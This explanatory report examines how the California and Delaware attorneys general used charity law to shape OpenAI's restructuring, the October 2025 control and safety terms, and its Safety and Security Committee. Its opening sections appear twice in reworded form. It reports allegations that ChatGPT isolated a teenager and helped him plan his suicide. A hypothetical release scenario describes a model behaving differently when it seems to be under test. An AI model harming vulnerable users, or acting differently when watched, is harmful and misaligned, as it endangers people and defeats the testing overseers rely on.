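# How the California and Delaware attorneys general used charity law to oversee safety at OpenAI

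## Why did two state attorneys general have a say in OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, polices charities and enforces consumer-protection law, among other duties. So when OpenAI set out in 2024 to take its business out of the charity's control, two attorneys general got involved: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the founders had incorporated the charity, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025, after long negotiations, both agreed not to contest a revised plan in return for commitments on nonprofit control and safety. California sued the company in November 2026 under different laws.

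In that review, both attorneys general relied on charity law rather than a statute about AI. Under a long-standing rule, a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose and cannot go to private gain. The rule was relevant to AI safety only because of the purpose OpenAI had chosen for itself.

### The charity and its company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit") in December 2015. It is now called the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. In 2020 the nonprofit restated its specific purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.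 The new wording also included supporting efforts to develop the technology safely. Though a Delaware corporation, the nonprofit registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the California attorney general's registry of charitable trusts in 2017.

Donations did not cover the computing power the research came to need. In 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit was a long way from receiving that money, because the company's profit cap stood "north of $250 billion", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026),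 a ruling in a suit that Musk later brought. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit received in exchange an equity stake worth the fair market value of what it gave up, based on an independent valuation.

From then on, the nonprofit held a financial claim on the company and the power to direct it. Its board tried to use that power in November 2023 by dismissing Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned, and OpenAI changed the board's membership.

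Under the first restructuring plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of OpenAI's business but kept a financial stake in it. Reuters reported the outline in September 2024, and OpenAI (2024) set it out on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said investors were willing to back it, but at the scale it now needed they wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure. By the district court's account, Altman had already shared restructuring plans in 2022 with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, and one of the aims was to remove the nonprofit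 from formal control.

### Two states, two sources of power

Delaware had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For most charities these are a definite group, such as a hospital's patients, but OpenAI's mission names everybody, so the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to the news reports, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her office made the review public in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January.

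California had a say because the charity works and keeps its property there. The state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. It covers "foreign" nonprofits, a legal term that includes those from other American states, if they do business or hold assets in California. The attorney general may investigate a charity's transactions to see whether it is carrying out its purposes. He may order anyone connected with the transactions to testify under oath and hand over documents, and he may go to court. These powers add to those he already has under common law, the rules judges have built up case by case.

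The two claims overlap, and it is legally unclear where one ends. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state that chartered a corporation to its internal governance, which here means Delaware law. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners argued that the doctrine covers matters like bylaws and board meetings, while California law governs the trust over OpenAI's assets because the nonprofit built up those assets in California. They relied on *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), a California appeal ruling under which the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The argument is reasonable, but deciding who controls a subsidiary seems to involve both governance and the disposal of a charitable asset, and the petitioners' distinction does not settle which state's law applies then.

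### Why it fell to public officials

Shareholders can sue directors who betray an ordinary company's interests, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too loosely defined to act for themselves. In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, could also sue. The court allowed this partly because it doubted that one office could watch every charity, but it still barred suits by the general public to protect charities from harassment. A ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission therefore cannot sue on that ground alone.

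Musk was better placed because he had given about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he tried to bring a case in two ways. One was to ask Bonta's office for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator. The office refused on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), a court filing. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that the office did not see how Musk's action would serve the public interest of the state. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the office's letter, which said it appeared that Musk "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". He had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets two months earlier.

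The other way was to sue as a donor, which Musk had done in August 2024. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt the restructuring because it was "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026, she ruled that a donor in his position had standing (the right to bring the claim) and left a jury to decide whether he had attached conditions to the money.

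The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. He called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The ruling on standing is still useful to large donors, though it is only one trial judge's reading of California law.

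OpenAI came to rely on the attorneys general in that litigation. It accused Musk of trying to "usurp" their authority over the restructuring, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*.

### Leverage without a licence

Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) Bonta's office agreed that it "shall not object". Neither office issued a licence, so news reports were imprecise when they said, as they often did, that OpenAI needed the two officials' approval. Each office could, however, delay OpenAI by investigating or suing.

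The California attorney general's office began by investigating. On 6 December 2024 a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI asking how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, what the assets were worth and what the restructuring plan was. The letter asked for a reply by 8 January, and that month the office referred to an "ongoing investigation", according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The letter made only requests, but the office could compel testimony if OpenAI declined.

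The attorneys general could have followed their questions with a lawsuit, and a state would have had a stronger case than Musk's. Nobody could have disputed an attorney general's standing to enforce a charitable trust. The case also would not have depended on the terms of one man's donations, because under the California decisions that the petitioners cited, everything owned by a corporation organized solely for charity is subject to a charitable trust, whoever gave it.

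OpenAI might still have won such a case, but much of its funding depended on restructuring by set deadlines. According to a New York Times report cited by the petitioners, the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024 would turn into debt if it did not become a for-profit business within two years. Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the whole of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) likewise described the SoftBank money as contingent on the change. OpenAI told Bonta in writing that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes" and that many other investors had stayed away because of the existing structure.

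In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk a quick trial that autumn on his central claim, but thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. A state suit on a similar timetable, with an order freezing the restructuring in the meantime, could have outlasted both funding deadlines even if OpenAI eventually won. There is no public record of whether either attorney general's office spelled this out to OpenAI. The attorneys general also had a reason to hold back, because a funding crisis would have damaged OpenAI's business, and the charity's stake in that business made up most of its wealth.

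### The petition and the reversal

Others wanted the offices to go further. On 9 April 2025 a coalition of about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta, as Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported. The petitioners asked him to investigate and sue, to stop the restructuring while he established the full value of the charitable assets, and then to move those assets to an independent nonprofit. They based their request on what happened in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became for-profit businesses and regulators made them fund new foundations. Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two of these foundations.

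That month, former OpenAI employees and outside experts sent both attorneys general a separate letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The signatories pointed out that the proposed plan would take away the officials' own power to protect the charity's purpose on the public's behalf, which they had as long as the charity controlled the business. This seems to me the better of the two arguments for anyone concerned about safety.

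## Why did two state attorneys general have a say in OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls it. In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, oversees charities and also enforces consumer-protection and other laws. So when OpenAI sought in 2024 to remove its business from the charity's control, two attorneys general had a say: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the founders had incorporated the charity, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025, after long negotiations, both agreed not to contest a revised plan in return for commitments on nonprofit control and safety. California sued the company in November 2026 under different laws.

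In that review, both officials relied on the long-standing rule that a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose and cannot go to private gain. Neither relied on a statute about AI. The rule was relevant to AI safety only because of the purpose OpenAI had chosen for itself.

### The charity and its company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit") in December 2015. It is now called the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. In 2020 the nonprofit restated its specific purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity, and supporting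 efforts to develop it safely. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but it registered to do business in California in January 2016 and joined the California attorney general's registry of charitable trusts in 2017.

Donations did not cover the computing power that the research came to need. In 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. That was a distant prospect because the profit cap stood "north of $250 billion", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a suit that Musk later brought. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially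 all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. In exchange, its lawyers wrote in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the nonprofit received an equity stake worth the fair market value of what it gave up, based on an independent valuation.

From then on the nonprofit held a financial claim on the company and the power to direct it. Its board tried to use that power in November 2023 by dismissing Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

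The first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI's business but kept its financial stake. News of the plan broke in September 2024, and OpenAI (2024) set it out on 27 December. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors were willing to back it but, at the scale it now needed, wanted ordinary shares and a simpler structure. In February, Bloomberg Law's commentary *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) argued that the law lets a charity abandon its purposes only under specific conditions, which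 OpenAI probably did not meet.

### Two states, two sources of power

Delaware had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For most charities these are a specific group, such as a hospital's patients, but OpenAI's mission names everybody. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) therefore describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to the news reports, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her office disclosed the review in a brief to the federal court hearing Musk's case, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported on 2 January.

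California's claim rested on the charity's operations and property in the state. Under the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, the attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The act covers nonprofits from other states, which the law calls "foreign", if they do business or hold assets in California. The attorney general may investigate a charity's transactions to see whether it is carrying out its purposes, order sworn testimony and documents, and go to court. These powers add to those the office has under common law, the rules judges have developed case by case.

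The two states' claims overlap, and it is legally unclear where one stops. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state that chartered a corporation, here Delaware, to its internal governance. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners argued that the doctrine covers matters like bylaws and board meetings, while California law governs the trust over OpenAI's assets because the nonprofit built up those assets in California. They relied on a California appeal ruling, *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), under which the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. The argument is respectable, but the petitioners' distinction does not settle which law governs a decision about who controls a subsidiary, because that decision looks like both internal governance and the disposal of a charitable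 asset.

### Why it fell to public officials

Shareholders can sue directors who betray an ordinary company's interests. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to act for themselves. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's own trustees, to sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one office. The general public still could not sue, which protected charities from harassing lawsuits. A ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI has abandoned its mission therefore cannot sue on that ground alone.

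Musk was better placed because he had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he tried two ways to bring a case. One was to ask Bonta's office for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator. The office refused on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Officials did not see how Musk's action would serve the public interest of the state, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes them as saying it seemed that Musk "seeks the charitable assets for his own use". He had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets two months earlier.

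Musk's other option was to sue as a donor, which he had done in August 2024. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to halt the restructuring because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026, she ruled that a donor in his position had standing, the right to bring the claim, but left a jury to decide whether he had attached conditions to his donations.

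Musk's lawsuit did not resolve whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline to sue, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes the dispute over dates. He called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The ruling on standing may still help large donors, though it is one trial judge's reading of California law.

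OpenAI came to rely on the attorneys general's authority over the restructuring in its fight with Musk. It accused him of trying to "usurp" that authority, according to MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states' authority over for-profit transition*.

### Leverage without a licence

Neither attorney general issued OpenAI a licence to restructure, but each could investigate or sue, and either step could delay the company. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection", and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's office agreed that it "shall not object". News reports often described this less precisely, saying that OpenAI needed the two officials' approval.

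As a first step, Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask for its restructuring plan, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. He asked for a reply by 8 January, and the office referred that month to an "ongoing investigation", according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The office could compel testimony if OpenAI declined these requests.

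A lawsuit could have followed the questions, and a state would have had a stronger case than Musk. OpenAI might have disputed California's authority over a Delaware corporation, but it could hardly have denied that attorneys general may enforce charitable trusts. The state's case also would not have depended on the terms of Musk's donations, because under the California decisions that the petitioners cited, all the assets of a corporation organized solely for charity are subject to a charitable trust, whoever gave them.

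OpenAI might still have won, but it had funding deadlines to meet. It had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on terms that gave it two years to become a for-profit business, or the investment would turn into debt, according to a New York Times report cited by the petitioners. Fortune reported that OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) likewise described the SoftBank money as contingent on the change. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed in writing to Bonta that the investments it had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes" and that many potential investors had declined because of the existing structure.

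In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk a quick trial that autumn on his central claim, but thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028. If a state suit had taken as long, with a court order freezing the restructuring in the meantime, it could have run past both funding deadlines even if OpenAI eventually won. Neither office describes having made that threat, though Not For Private Gain's *November update* quotes Jennings as later saying "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The offices also had a reason to hold back, because most of the charity's wealth was its stake in the business, which a funding crisis would have damaged.

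### The petition and the reversal

Others wanted the offices to go further. On 9 April 2025, a coalition of about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta, as Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) reported. The coalition asked him to investigate and sue, to stop the restructuring while he established the full value of the charitable assets, and then to move those assets to an independent nonprofit. Its model was how California regulators treated nonprofit health providers that became businesses in the 1990s, when they made the providers fund new foundations. The Markup noted that Blue Cross of California gave more than $3 billion in stock to two such foundations.

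That month, former OpenAI employees and outside experts sent a separate open letter to both attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* pointed out that the officials could currently protect the charity's purpose on the public's behalf, but would lose that power under the proposed plan. This argument matters more for safety, because a rich, independent foundation would have had no say in how OpenAI built and released its models.

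On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. Swift and Whitford (2025) reported in *OpenAI's nonprofit pivot is progress in eyes of regulators* that both offices saw this as progress but wanted considerably more detail before approving the new plan.

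The two attorneys general were probably the most important source of pressure behind OpenAI's reversal, because of their power over its funding. This is an inference from their position, and their own press releases are not enough to prove it. The Delaware Department of Justice says the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI's own statement supports at least the engagement. Both offices were also asking questions months before OpenAI changed course. But neither side has published their exchanges, and OpenAI was dealing with the petition, the open letter and Musk's lawsuit in the same weeks.

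OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May. They wrote that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was contemplating a conversion. This was correct about OpenAI's latest plan, which was then ten days old, but the petitioners had been describing the December plan. The lawyers also argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were principally its equity interests, which nobody had diverted, and that the health-care precedents rested on a statute specific to health facilities. How the assets are defined affects what the charity would be owed. If they are only equity, a fair number of shares in the new company would fully compensate the charity. But if control over how AGI develops is also an asset the charity holds in trust, it is hard to say what price would be fair.

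The lawyers neither contested nor conceded Bonta's power to act. They wrote that arguments about the scope of his authority, the internal affairs doctrine and the choice between California and Delaware law were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both offices. In the October memorandum, OpenAI signed a recital that lists the nonprofit among the out-of-state charities that California supervises, but each side reserved its rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. No court has ruled on how far either attorney general's power over OpenAI extends, and it is not known whether a judge would have stopped the December plan.

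## What did the attorneys general ask for, and what did OpenAI promise?

In late summer 2025, while still reviewing OpenAI's revised plan, both offices turned their attention to ChatGPT's effect on children. On 25 August a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other technology companies about chatbots that held sexual or manipulative conversations with minors. The next day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from his family and helped him plan his death. Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, the following week, and on 5 September they wrote to its board.

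### The letter of 5 September

The letter cited Raine's death and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, where a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," the two officials wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Their legal reason for stepping in was that safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", and they said their offices would require and enforce it. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes a passage in which they argued that OpenAI needed "adequate safety measures" to avoid harming humanity before it could benefit humanity.

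The letter took charity law further than the restructuring dispute had. That dispute was about who controlled OpenAI and what the nonprofit's assets were worth, whereas the letter applied OpenAI's founding purpose to how a consumer product affects teenagers. OpenAI could have objected that its mission concerns AGI and ChatGPT is not AGI, but a charity meant to benefit all of humanity would struggle to argue that its mission lets it disregard harm to some people. No court has ruled on the point. Bonta and Jennings also addressed their demand to "the AI industry", but OpenAI's mission doesn't bind other companies, such as Google or Meta.

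The attorneys general made fairly general requests for more information about OpenAI's safety precautions and governance, and for immediate remedial measures, according to News Flow's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI ‘harm to children will not be tolerated’*. They also reminded the board that the restructuring plan was still subject to their review. Miller (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, took this to mean that the restructuring could be in jeopardy if OpenAI did not deploy its products safely. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the company was "fully committed to addressing the Attorneys General's concerns", WJBC reported.

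OpenAI changed ChatGPT that month, but it had announced the main changes on 2 September, three days before the letter. Parents would be able to link their account to their child's, set age-appropriate rules for the model's behaviour and be notified if the system detected acute distress, according to *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death* (2025). The parental controls went live on 29 September. OpenAI was also working on software to predict a user's age. Bonta told Bloomberg News that he wanted the company to go further and verify ages, in an interview carried by Insurance Journal as *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

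The announcement came before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The letter may have hurried the launch, but so may the Raines' lawsuit, the press coverage or the August letter from the 44 attorneys general. The Wilmington meeting took place in the same week as the announcement, which makes the causes even harder to separate. The case that the pending review had some influence is stronger. Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, met Bonta in September, and Bonta said afterwards that he was "encouraged". He also said that the restructuring gave OpenAI an incentive beyond user safety to make changes. Bonta had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI did need his office not to object to the restructuring.

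### Control, mission and safety in the October terms

Seven weeks after the letter, the negotiations ended with two documents whose terms largely matched. OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) dated 27 October, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. Both documents concerned the revised restructuring, which they call the recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted to put the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure the nonprofit was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

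The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N stock. It owned only 26% of the PBC at closing, slightly less than Microsoft, so ordinary shares would not give it control. Class N stock gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and also lets it remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create other shares that vote on directors, among other steps. These rights last as long as the nonprofit holds the stock, and only the nonprofit's board can decide to give it up.

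Other shareholders can also remove directors under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). They need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, investors and employees, who together held 74% at closing, would have needed about nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds without the nonprofit. The nonprofit would still have chosen the replacements. This is a limited threat, though it might matter to a director who put the mission first at great cost to investors.

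The PBC must have the same mission as the nonprofit and must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out that mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain pointed out, however, that the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

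The certificate does require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", without balancing it against shareholders' interests as a PBC's directors usually would. Not For Private Gain considered this the most important of the 20 concessions it counted, but regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

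A duty to consider only the mission also gives directors little guidance where the mission is unclear. OpenAI's published one-line version, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, does not mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI's changes to its mission statement put profits ahead of product safety. Jennings's office described the mission more broadly, as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. Even under that description, directors must decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

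The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices for model development and deployment across OpenAI, and it can require mitigation measures, including halting a release. The PBC and the nonprofit had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives the board's regular information and any other safety information it sees.

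Within a year, a second nonprofit director had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone. At closing, seven of the eight nonprofit directors also sat on the PBC's board, so this would still leave six of the original eight on both. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who sit on both boards will know the business better. Not For Private Gain worried that people appointed to supervise the PBC could become loyal mainly to the PBC, which would make the power to appoint and remove directors meaningless. The MOU's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

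### How much of this was new

Neither the halt power nor Kolter's role as SSC chair was new. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the SSC, "along with the full board", could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, as quoted in The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. The MOU also says that the SSC "has and will continue to have" this power, and that the approval right must be "consistent with current practice".

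Some of the MOU's wording does seem to go further than the 2024 announcement. The announcement paired the SSC with the full board, whereas the MOU gives the authority to the committee and makes clear that it applies even to a model that passes OpenAI's risk thresholds. Whether this changed anything depends on the powers the nonprofit's board set out for the SSC in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

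The duty to put the mission ahead of profit also predates the October rule. Until 2025 it applied to everything the company did, and the October rule preserved part of it. The table, which draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows why the outcome can look like either a gain or a loss.

| | Structure from 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
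| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of the company's management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints PBC directors, can remove them, and approves safety decisions |
| Halting a release | SSC and full board, from September 2024 | No stated role for the nonprofit | SSC, backed by a contract with the PBC |
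| Governing AGI once it exists | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right |

The attorneys general obtained a great deal compared with the first plan, but they preserved a smaller area of nonprofit control than OpenAI's structure already provided, and added some procedure around it. The contract between the SSC and the PBC was new, as was the PBC's duty to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. OpenAI also had to give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, whereas before the MOU the nonprofit's board could have reduced its own committee's authority without telling anyone.

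### A hypothetical release

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model. The model falls below every threshold that would require stronger safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. Management wants to launch it next week, before a rival releases its own. Some members of the SSC have doubts, because the model behaved differently when it appeared to recognize that it was being tested.

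The committee first has to learn of the problem. Kolter's right to information covers what reaches the PBC's board, so he might not hear through this right of a worrying result that stays with the research team. The PBC must also give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could therefore ask, through the nonprofit, for researchers to run further tests, but it would have to know that they were needed.

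The SSC can then demand changes, such as more testing or a release to fewer users, or it can halt the launch. The MOU expressly allows the committee to do this even when the model has passed. The power belongs to the committee, so Kolter presumably could not use it alone. When OpenAI announced the committee's independent role in 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all also sit on the PBC's board.

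If the SSC orders a halt, the PBC's contract with the nonprofit and a rule in its certificate of incorporation both bind it to comply. The rule bars the PBC's directors from overruling the committee on the grounds that a delay would reduce revenue or please a competitor. They could still disagree with the committee about what serves the mission. A director might sincerely believe that the model will help doctors and scientists, and that humanity is better off having it sooner. A director could also argue that revenue pays for the mission, so a costly delay harms it. OpenAI describes its structure as one in which "mission and commercial success advance together". The rule excludes shareholders' interests as a reason, but it would be hard to prove that a director who cited the mission was really thinking about the share price.

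If the PBC refused and prepared to launch anyway, the nonprofit could try to enforce the contract, although the text is not public and the remedies it provides are unclear. The nonprofit could also remove the PBC's directors, which OpenAI says it can do "at any time", and appoint others who would order management to stop. This is a stronger formal power than most outside regulators have over a product launch. But nearly all of the PBC's directors also sit on the nonprofit's board, so that board would have to vote to remove its own members from the PBC's board. An open clash between the two boards is therefore unlikely, and the same few directors would more probably settle the dispute in private. If they sided with management, the attorneys general could step in on the ground that the nonprofit's directors had failed in their duty to the mission.

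The nonprofit also has financial reasons to favour a launch. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, and it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the SSC toward speed. The SSC's members are not allowed to weigh stockholders' interests when they decide about safety, but the nonprofit is itself a stockholder and can spend its gains on charity, so members could easily regard that money as part of the mission.

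### Deciding what counts as safety

In the hypothetical, everyone agreed that the question was about safety, but the agreements do not define "safety and security", though the term covers whatever the SSC's members do in that role. Almost a year later, OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The phrase clearly covers testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. It is less obvious whether it covers a chatbot's emotional tone, or a decision to let the chatbot discuss sex.

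OpenAI faced such a decision two weeks before it signed the MOU. Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" from December, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The company could treat this as a product decision, in which directors may consider profit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, treated it as a matter of child safety. If she was right, the directors would have to ignore the revenue, and the SSC would be entitled to approve or reject the change.

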